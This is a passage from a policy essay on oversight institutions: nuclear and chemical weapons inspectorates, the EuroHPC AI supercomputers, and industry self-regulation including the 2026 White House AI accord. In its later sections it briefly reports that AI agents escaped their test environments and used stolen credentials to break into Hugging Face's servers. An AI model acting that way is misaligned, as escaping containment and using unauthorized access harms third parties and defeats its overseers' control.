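Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and the United States later bombed nuclear sites. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The IAEA (2025) reported in September that an Iranian law had suspended cooperation on 2 July. Iran and the agency then agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, and by November inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution, urging Iran to comply fully and account for its enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling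 the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

A new war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities. In June the Board voted 21 to 3 to demand that Iran declare its remaining uranium (Dawn, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*, 2026). Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that by November the only recent inspections had been at the Bushehr power station, which the bombing had spared. Iran still had not revealed what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

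Before the war, the agency knew a good deal, but its members were slow to act on it. It has known much less since the war, and several of its members helped cause this. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports the argument of Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, that holding Iran responsible confuses cause and effect and blames the victim. The Western governments reply that the inspectors have long been ready to return and that no technical obstacle prevents them.

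The danger of another attack explains Iran's refusal to admit inspectors better than its failure to report on its stockpile, since it could describe the stockpile without taking inspectors into a ruined tunnel. But Iran may fear that any location it gives the agency will become a target. The United States bombed the sites, sits on the agency's Board and co-wrote the resolutions demanding to know where the uranium is. Grossi's staff are forbidden to disclose secrets to any government, but Iran has little reason to trust that rule to protect its stockpile.

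### The same two votes in Vienna and New York

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions; Russia, China and Niger voted against (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a US proposal in the Council to extend the mandate of a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran. The proposal had 11 votes in favour, and no other member voted against it (Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)). The two governments had been unable to block the Board's decision in Vienna because they have no veto there.

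The sanctions existed because the 2015 negotiators had found a way around the veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025. Russia says the underlying resolution has since expired, leaving no legal basis for the sanctions. The rule protected the decision to restore sanctions from a veto, but not the later decision to keep paying experts to monitor compliance.

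The General Assembly now meets after each veto, so the country that cast it has to listen to complaints. The Assembly debated this veto on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). But it has almost no way to punish any of the five permanent members. When the Council discussed the Board's report on 27 October, Grossi again asked Iran for access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions.

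### Syria and the investigation that Russia ended

Syria joined the OPCW in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States and Russia, Syria's ally, had agreed that Syria would hand over its chemical weapons, and the OPCW oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Chemical attacks continued. From 2014 the OPCW had a fact-finding mission in the country, but governments had allowed it to establish only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them.

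In August 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously to fill this gap by creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. Over two years the team blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard gas. Its mandate was due to run out in November 2017, just as it was finishing its report on a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

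Russia vetoed an extension on 24 October, saying the Council should read the report first. The report came out two days later and blamed the Syrian government. Russia rejected it, complaining that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun, and then vetoed two more extensions, the last for only 30 days. Russia's own draft would have kept the team going but ordered a new investigation of the attack, and it won little support.

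The complaint about the site visit had some merit, since investigators would rather examine the crater in person. The team had judged the area too dangerous and relied on samples, witnesses and pictures. But shutting the team down could not make its investigation more thorough. Its reports had also contained findings unwelcome to both sides in the war, which makes it harder to dismiss the team as a Western tool.

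### The vote of 2018

Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW's assembly, the Conference of the States Parties, where no state has a veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that established the organisation, the Conference must first seek consensus on matters of substance. If it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a two-thirds majority of members present and voting is enough. On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. With 106 votes cast, the proposal needed 71. Because abstentions and absences do not count, fewer than half of the 193 members were able to give the organisation a major new power.

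Russia objected that the OPCW was a technical body and that only the Security Council could assign blame for such attacks. It also argued that the decision amounted to an amendment of the Convention. A single vote against an amendment defeats it, so Russia could have blocked the decision alone if it had been treated as one. Supporters answered that the Convention already requires the Conference to review members' compliance, which is difficult without asking who broke the rules.

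The supporters seem to have the better reading, since naming a culprit adds no new obligation for anyone. Still, Russia had joined an organisation whose inspectors did not name culprits, and a majority changed that against its will. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, reports that majority voting speeds up decisions but makes it harder to persuade states to join if they expect to lose. Smaller organisations and those dealing with security more often require unanimity. Russia nevertheless stayed in the OPCW after losing. It opposed the budget for the new team and lost that vote as well.

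The new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020, blaming Syria's air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Later reports blamed the air force for attacks on Saraqib and Douma, and the Islamic State group for one on Marea. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organisation. A majority could do little more than that. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil 2024), which studies both inspectorates as possible models for AI, notes that stricter measures stalled in the Security Council, where Syria had Russia's support.

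None of this compensated anyone, and survivors of the Ghouta attack had no claim against the OPCW for certifying, while attacks continued, that weapons had been destroyed. Both inspectorates have legal immunity in their member states. Countries can take disputes over the IAEA's statute to the International Court of Justice, but families of people killed in gas attacks cannot bring claims there.

### Whether the inspectorates have failed

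Critics can point out that nobody outside Iran can locate its stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium, and that Syria gassed its own citizens for years after joining the OPCW. If inspectorates are meant to stop such things, the IAEA and the OPCW have failed at some of their most important tasks.

Defenders of the inspectorates answer that an inspector's job is to establish facts, and that governments believe inspectors when they would not believe one another. In the Khan Shaykhun inquiry, the OPCW's laboratories could compare sarin from the town with chemicals Syria had handed over, because the OPCW had overseen the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. The investigators found that the sarin had very probably come from an ingredient made for that stockpile. An American laboratory might have reached the same conclusion, but few governments friendly to Syria would have taken it seriously.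 Similarly, Netanyahu's accusation about Turquzabad became much harder to dismiss once inspectors had found uranium there.

Iraq provides the strongest evidence for this defence. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. The American government insisted otherwise and invaded two weeks later. The inspectors turned out to be right. Their findings were more accurate than those of the world's best-funded intelligence services, but did not change the decision to invade.

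The inspectorates' credibility has limits, however. Russia promoted the doubts of two former OPCW inspectors about the Douma attack, although an OPCW inquiry rejected their criticisms and a new OPCW team later confirmed that Syria was responsible. A government can also accept a finding and still vote to protect an ally.

The number of members does not explain these failures well. The OPCW's 193 members acted after the Security Council's 15 could not, because the larger body had no veto. The veto does not fully explain them either, since Russia and China also had it in 2006 and chose to punish Iran. A veto makes enforcement depend on whether five governments are getting along, and majority voting removes that condition only for measures the majority has the power to take.

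Making inspections hard to block only helps if members request them. No member of the OPCW requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, although any member can demand one of another at about 12 hours' notice. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, so the inspected country's allies cannot easily protect it.

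## EuroHPC: AI supercomputers owned in common

Nuclear inspectors check what governments do with their own material and equipment. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, by contrast, owns some of Europe's most powerful computers and gives researchers and companies time on them, but its founding rules do not make it anyone's job to check what those users compute.

EuroHPC is a joint undertaking, a legal body through which the EU and its partners fund and run a research programme. It dates from 2018, has its seat in Luxembourg and is due to close at the end of 2033. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* sets out its main rules, which the Council of the European Union amended in 2024 and 2026. The EU, represented by the Commission, is a member, as are all 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway. Other countries, such as Switzerland and Türkiye, can be members if they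 take part in certain EU programmes.

Private organisations can also join. The 2021 regulation named two associations, one for the supercomputing industry and one for data, AI and robotics, and allowed others to join. Private members must together bring in at least €900 million but have no vote. Their chairs attend board meetings as observers.

EuroHPC is a legal person, so it can own machines, sign contracts and be sued. A forum can therefore treat it as a single actor, which removes one of the difficulties Mark Bovens saw with shared bodies, but EuroHPC does not run its own computers.

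### One machine, layer by layer

An AI Factory combines a supercomputer built or adapted for AI with a data centre and staff who help people use it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) created the category, mainly so that European start-ups could train AI models on public supercomputers. The network has 19 AI Factories, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion* (2026).

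One of them is the Dutch AI Factory, NLAIF, for which EuroHPC JU (2026) sought a hardware supplier in March. The EU may pay up to half the cost of buying and running a machine like this, and the host country covers the rest. EuroHPC will own the machine, and a Dutch foundation whose members include the research institute TNO will manage it. Austria's AI:AT has a similar structure. It will stand at TU Wien, a university in Vienna, but a separate organisation will operate it, according to EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of “AI:AT”* (2026).

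Each funder gets computing time in proportion to what it pays. If the EU pays half the cost of the Dutch machine, it gets half the hours, and the Netherlands gets the other half. EuroHPC's Governing Board sets the conditions for using the EU's hours. Public bodies, small firms and publicly funded research projects generally get them free, usually after peer review of their proposals. Commercial users pay market prices and can have at most 20 percent of the EU's share.

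EuroHPC must compensate people for damage its own staff cause, but the regulation exempts it from liability for how a host operates its machines. If an engineer at the Dutch foundation carelessly exposed a hospital's data, the hospital would have to claim against the foundation, not EuroHPC, which owns the computer. Europol's current law, by contrast, lets a victim claim from either partner. The exemption is less harsh for EuroHPC's users than it would be in a joint police operation, because the hospital would at least know who was running the machine.

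### How votes follow contributions

The Commission and each participating state appoint one representative to the Governing Board. They try to reach consensus and vote if they can't. The Commission always has half the votes and must cast them as a block, so nothing passes without it. How the states divide the other half depends on the decision:

- **General matters**, such as the administrative budget and the conditions for using the EU's hours. Each state has an equal vote, and a decision needs the Commission plus at least half of the states' votes.
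- **Choosing hosts and planning purchases.** A decision needs the Commission plus 55 percent of the EU countries, which must contain 65 percent of their combined population.
- **Buying or disposing of a particular machine.** States vote in proportion to what they have committed to that machine, and a decision needs 75 percent of all votes, including those of absent members.

To illustrate the last rule, suppose three countries host a €200 million machine. The EU pays €100 million, country A €60 million, B €30 million and C €10 million, so the Commission has 50 percent of the votes, A has 30, B has 15 and C has 5. The Commission and A together have 80 percent, enough to sell the machine or make any other decision over the objections of B and C. A can block a sale because the others have only 70 percent. When a single country hosts a machine, it has all of the states' votes, and neither it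 nor the Commission can act without the other.

The Commission keeps half the votes even when the EU pays a smaller share of the cost. For mid-range supercomputers, that share is at most 35 percent. A member that fails to pay its contribution loses its vote until it pays.

Voting by contribution makes it fairly clear who is responsible for a poor decision to buy or sell a machine, but it has little to do with how people use the machine in between. The general voting rule covers the conditions of use, so a country that has paid nothing towards the Dutch computer has as much say over the EU's half of its hours as any other state.

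### Who audits the money

The host must set up a certified audit of running costs and computing time, and report to the board by 31 January each year. The Commission's internal auditor has the same powers over EuroHPC as over the Commission. National audit authorities can check their own country's contributions. The EU's public prosecutor and its anti-fraud office, OLAF, can inspect premises if they suspect fraud. The Commission can suspend the EU's funding if other members don't pay their share.

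The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, also examines EuroHPC's accounts, and published its latest findings in its *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025). It approved the accounts of all eleven joint undertakings, including EuroHPC, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors approves 2024 accounts of EU Joint Undertakings*. But it warned that EuroHPC would have great difficulty reaching its target for private members' contributions, the Austrian research site era.gv.at (2025) reported. EuroHPC had not given those members more ways to contribute.

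The warning shows that someone outside EuroHPC compares its funding promises with the results and publishes the difference. It concerned contributions from private members, so it can't be used to predict whether private investors will pay for the much larger projects EuroHPC is now planning.

### A dangerous model on a public machine

A start-up could win free computing time on the Dutch machine by proposing a medical chatbot, then use some of that time to train a model on stolen patient records, or to train one that helps people make a pathogen. The regulations contain a few checks that might catch this.

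Since 2024, projects seeking time on the AI machines have had to show, before training starts, that they propose "trustworthy and ethical" AI that respects EU values. The 2024 amendment that added this condition doesn't define "trustworthy" or "ethical", and a dishonest applicant can describe a harmless project. It is also unclear whether the condition applies to the host country's hours, because the amendment placed it among the rules for the board, which otherwise controls only the EU's share.

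The host could probably notice something during training if it looked. But the 2021 regulation requires hosts to protect users' personal data, trade secrets and other confidential information, and does not require them to examine what users train. The board monitors how many hours each country and type of user receives. EuroHPC's executive director monitors compliance with "access rights", which might cover a user who abandons the approved project, but the regulation does not mention the content of users' models.

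Afterwards, most users have to openly share what they have learned, so other researchers might spot a problem. Small firms doing private innovation are exempt, which means many of the start-ups the AI Factories are meant to serve would not have to publish anything.

An auditor could thus establish how many hours the start-up used and what they cost without learning what it had trained. Police licence plate logs, though flawed, do have a field for the reason for each search. The regulations neither require anyone to report a suspicious model nor specify who could stop a training run. Access terms or hosting agreements could add such duties, but the regulations do not require this.

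This silence has a reasonable defence. The regulations deal with buying and sharing computers, while other laws deal with stolen data and dangerous products. A host that routinely read its users' code would also put off companies with secrets to protect. But data protection authorities and the police can act only on violations they know about, and the host is the most likely to notice one.

The start-up would be responsible for what it did, but everyone else, including the reviewers, the host and EuroHPC, could have done their jobs properly. The case is therefore closer to Braham and van Hees's responsibility void than to fragmented responsibility, and more coordination between the members would not fix it. Somebody would have to create a new duty, and the founders of any joint international AI laboratory that relied on shared computers would have to do the same.

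### The 2026 law on gigafactories

AI Factories are suited mainly to training medium-sized models. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) added AI gigafactories, meant for the next generation of frontier models. The regulation estimates that these models will need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factories have. The European Parliament (2025) approved the proposal with amendments, but the Council only had to consult Parliament and could depart from its text.

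EuroHPC opened the competition on 30 July 2026. It is seeking up to seven gigafactories, four with at least 75,000 AI processors each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reported that the Commission wants them operational by mid-2028.

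A consortium, probably made up mostly of companies, will build and run each one. The EU can contribute up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating states must at least match that. The consortium pays for everything else, including running costs.

The law let the public side either buy part of the equipment or promise to buy computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the tender uses the second option. EuroHPC would therefore be a customer of the gigafactories, not their owner, except perhaps where a consortium expands an existing AI Factory. The EU has committed €1 billion so far, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

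| | AI Factory | Gigafactory under the 2026 tender |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The EU, up to half; the host country, the rest | The consortium, with the EU and states committed to buying time |
| Who owns the computers | EuroHPC | The consortium or its partners |
| Who runs them | A host organisation in the host country | A host chosen by the consortium |
| Who allocates time | The Governing Board and the host country, each for its share | The public buyers for their share; the consortium for the rest |
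| Who sets liability for running them | The hosting agreement, with EuroHPC exempt from liability for the host's operation | The hosting agreement, "where appropriate" |

If the states exactly match the EU's maximum contribution, the public buyers get about a third of the computing time, and the consortium can sell the rest.

Each gigafactory will have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that help pay for the gigafactory. The consortium must get this body's approval before making major changes to ownership or purpose, or giving computing time to foreign customers who might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests. The consortium otherwise manages itself, so the law does not require the body's approval for a dangerous training run by a European customer.

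The agreement between EuroHPC and each consortium might go further. It has to provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the EU to protect its security and other strategic interests, which a model that could help terrorists would seem to threaten. Whether the clause covers such a model will depend on its wording. EuroHPC is still collecting bids, with the last deadline on 4 February 2027 (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)), so negotiators have time to include wording that does.

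The law is again more precise about money. When a gigafactory has sites in several countries, each site has its own host, which is "severally responsible" to the EU, meaning that it answers only for the money it receives. If a Spanish site misspent its grant, the EU could not claim the money from a Finnish partner. Under joint and several liability it could, which would give the partners more reason to watch each other. The partners' consortium agreement must also divide liability between the hosts, but it need not give outsiders a claim against all of them.

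The amendment also removed a sentence requiring EuroHPC's supercomputers to "focus on civilian applications" and added security uses to EuroHPC's aims. The EU could already demand access for its security and defence, but reviewers can no longer cite that sentence when rejecting a military project.

### The AI Act and customers of customers

The EU AI Act regulates how people develop, sell and use AI, but it does not clearly fill the gap. The 2026 regulation mentions the Act only in the first paragraph of its preamble and does not divide any duties under it between the consortium, the public buyers and the users. Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* reports that gigafactories must comply with the Act, but this leaves open what a company must do if it only rents out computers. Such a company could fall outside the Act's main categories, like the tool providers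 discussed in *Regulating AI Agents*, and the duties would then fall mainly on whoever trained the model.

AI developed in the gigafactories will follow European safety and ethics standards, according to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, an article on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The regulation does not make anyone responsible for checking this and does not repeat the "trustworthy and ethical" condition from 2024. That condition may not apply to the gigafactories, because it belongs to a provision on EuroHPC supercomputers, which the law defines as machines that EuroHPC owns at least in part.

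The tender makes it harder still to know who is training what. It lets global cloud companies act as large early customers, because European demand may not fill the gigafactories at first. Open Future objects that some of these are the companies whose dominance the project is supposed to reduce. The bigger problem for oversight is that they can resell the capacity to their own customers and keep control of those services. Someone training a dangerous model could be a customer of a cloud company that is itself a customer of the consortium, and the public governance body might never learn that person's name.

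The tender requires gigafactories to keep operational data under EU jurisdiction, which would help an investigator reconstruct what happened. But the cloud companies' services, where an investigator would have the most trouble finding the user, may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions.

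## Oversight shared between companies, from nuclear operators to AI labs

Private companies can join EuroHPC but have no vote on its board. In some industries, companies have set up oversight bodies in which they hold all the votes. The members are then checking themselves, which is an obvious weakness. But people who run the same kind of plant or software know where to look for trouble, often better than a government inspector does.

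### American nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The staff there made a similar mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the firm that designed both reactors then urged his colleagues to send operators clearer instructions, but nobody sent them to Three Mile Island.

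American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, partly so that such warnings would get through. Every company that runs a commercial power reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO collects reports of failures and near misses and shares the lessons with other plants.

It also inspects its members. Roughly every two years, a team of about 20 people spends two weeks at a plant, watching crews work and interviewing staff. Some of the team are on loan from other companies, so the industry calls this peer review. A visiting shift supervisor knows which shortcuts are tempting because her own crew has tried them.

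INPO gives the plant's chief executive its findings and a rating from 1 (best) to 5, but publishes neither. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of the institute, describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives one another's ratings. In Mark Bovens's terms, this is a forum made up entirely of other actors. It can judge well and embarrass executives, but people who live near the plants cannot attend.

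INPO defends the secrecy by arguing that staff speak more frankly when their words won't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, which is plausible. Public Citizen, a consumer group, spent years trying to get reports that INPO had given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make such material public.

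### Insurers and the federal regulator

INPO cannot fine a utility or shut down a reactor. Its members listen to it partly because a bad rating makes their insurance more expensive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, covers damage to their plants. It requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings, which are not public, when it sets premiums.

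The utilities also share the cost of harm to other people. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys liability insurance for its own site. If the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. A company in Arizona could owe a large sum for a mistake in Pennsylvania, so it has a good reason to want the other company's plants inspected. In the imaginary case of Alder, Birch and Cedar, joint liability gave each city the same motive.

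INPO's criticism carries more force because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can impose fines and close plants, as Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years, but the owner was able to ignore it until March 1987, when the commission closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, much like the earlier criticism, and the company's chief executive and president both left soon afterwards.

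American reactors became more reliable after 1979, with far fewer unplanned shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same years, so it is hard to say how much.

Both overseers can also miss the same fault. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO and the commission had both inspected the plant for years. The owner later paid $28 million after prosecutors accused its staff of misleading the commission. Colin Scott had warned that overlapping overseers could fail together.

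### A shared list of terrorist images

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017 for a narrower purpose, to run a database they had announced the year before. The database stores hashes of terrorist images and videos rather than the files themselves. A hash is a digital fingerprint that software computes from a file and can use to recognise copies without anyone having to view them.

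A member company that finds a terrorist video on its own service, such as a beheading, can add the hash to the database with a label describing the content. Other members' software checks new uploads against the database. If one matches, the company is supposed to decide under its own rules whether to remove it. The system is fast and gives a site with only two moderators some of the benefit of Facebook's thousands of moderators. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in a day and shared the hashes of more than 800 altered versions.

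Complaints are harder to handle. A Syrian journalist might upload footage of an execution as evidence of a war crime, and a large platform might classify the same footage as propaganda and add its hash to the shared database. A small site then blocks the journalist's copy automatically. He can complain to that site, and EU law requires many platforms to explain such decisions and consider complaints about them. If he wins, the site restores his video, but the hash can stay in the database and other sites may keep blocking the footage. He may never learn that the database was involved or which company made the entry, and that company doesn't have to explain its decision to him.

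He is also unlikely to get any money. American law protects platforms from most claims over content they remove, and the forum can point out that it removed nothing. Responsibility is divided here, much as it was in San Francisco's licence plate searches.

### Douek's content cartels

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek made the best-known criticism of these arrangements in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). She defines a content cartel as a group of platforms that cooperate to remove material or people from their services without adequate outside oversight. She objects that outsiders cannot see what is in the forum's database, so they cannot know whether the forum removes too much or too little.

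Douek also argues that cooperation spreads the largest companies' judgements to the rest of the industry. A small platform has little reason to overrule a hash from YouTube, especially if governments are threatening to punish it for leaving terrorist content up. As platforms' decisions become more alike, a video wrongly blocked on one is less likely to stay up on another. Governments can also get speech removed by pressing companies to cooperate, without having to defend an order in court.

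She accepts that cooperation has benefits, particularly for small platforms and for dealing with plainly illegal material, such as images of child abuse. She wants independent scrutiny of this cooperation rather than a ban.

The forum has responded to such criticism by stressing that members share hashes, not users' data, and that each company decides for itself how to handle a match. Its reforms included becoming an independent non-profit with its own staff, setting up an advisory committee of officials, academics and civil society groups, and publishing regular transparency reports. It also commissioned an assessment of its effect on human rights, published in 2021, and widened the database's categories, which had relied heavily on a UN sanctions list dominated by Islamist groups.

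These changes give outsiders more information and a way to advise, but the journalist still has no one who can order a hash removed. Whether every company decides for itself also depends on how companies handle matches. If most of them block matches automatically, the company that added the hash has in effect decided for all of them. Publishing how often members overrule a match would settle much of this argument.

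### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members fund the Forum and run its board. It publishes guidance on testing models and helps pay for safety research.

In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse them and worrying new capabilities. If Anthropic's staff discover wording that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, they can warn OpenAI before the trick spreads. INPO similarly shares reports of stuck valves among nuclear operators.

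But the Frontier Model Forum has nothing like INPO's inspections. It has announced no power to enter a member's offices, rate its safety or order a change. If a company ignored a warning, it would face no penalty from the forum, and outsiders would have no way to find out.

AI companies also have weaker reasons to police one another than nuclear operators did. American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing a neighbour how they ran a plant. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff. No law requires Google to help pay for the damage if an OpenAI model causes a disaster, and the companies don't all depend on an insurer that sets premiums by safety rating.

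AI labs share a reputation. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had reached outside their test environments. In OpenAI's case, a swarm of AI agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A voter alarmed by that story may not care which lab was to blame. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the same predicament among nuclear utilities, but it took an insurer and a regulator to turn their shared fear into inspections.

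### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do, in training and in use, and an internal team that checks whether those controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to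 set standards.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them.

It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Reuters reported them in a story carried as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The full timetable is in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

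- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

The auditor may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. This may not matter much, since the audit and the standards could develop together. A bigger problem, as Stan points out, is that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet every deadline by hiring a firm in December and still have no findings to show a year later.

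The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments, in which seven companies promised the Biden White House that independent experts would carry out some of their security testing. O'Brien and Miller noted that those commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The new accord provides for an auditor, whose report will go to the board committee. People outside the company, including the task force, would apparently have to ask to see it.

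### Who hires and fires the auditor

The company chooses its auditor, and the accord's known terms do not stop it from paying the auditor directly or dismissing one it dislikes. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, notes that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps to design a company's controls and then assesses them. An auditor could also agree to examine so little that the company is bound to pass. Although Schellman sells AI audits and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms could do them, Desai's criticism is still valid.

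Financial auditing has had the same problem for much longer. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, slightly more for other services than for the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many of those services to the companies they audit. It also put an independent committee of the board in charge of hiring, paying and supervising the auditor, and created a public body to inspect audit firms. American listed companies still pay their auditors and can dismiss them, but they have to announce a dismissal within four business days, and the auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account of the dismissal.

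The accord's board committee resembles the one in that law. Adding the disclosure rule would take little effort and would make it awkward to replace an auditor who had found a serious problem.

A bolder remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For a random group, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people recheck some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

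The experiment is strong evidence that audit results are distorted when companies pay their own auditors. It would be harder to copy in AI, because competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, whereas a second team can check a smoke reading by measuring the same chimney. Few organisations have the skills to evaluate frontier models, so there may not be enough to assign at random. A common fund would be easier to arrange, since six companies could start paying into one immediately.

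The companies' own proposals for legislation have mostly let them choose their evaluators. Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, would have each developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The company later circulated a draft bill in Congress that added some protection. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and tell it about certain imminent risks within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

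The duty to report to the government improves on the accord because the findings go to someone the company does not employ. The payment rule is weaker than it looks, because it protects only this year's fee and an evaluator may also be thinking about next year's contract.

OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal and concluded that it worked out federal preemption, which would replace state AI laws, in far more detail than it did the assessors the system would depend on. Most of those assessors do not exist yet.

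### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator relies on what employees are willing to tell it. In October 2026, OpenAI and three of its safety researchers fell out publicly over a closely related issue.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR released a detailed report in late August. OpenAI then dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) includes both sides' accounts.

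OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he did not learn what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly.

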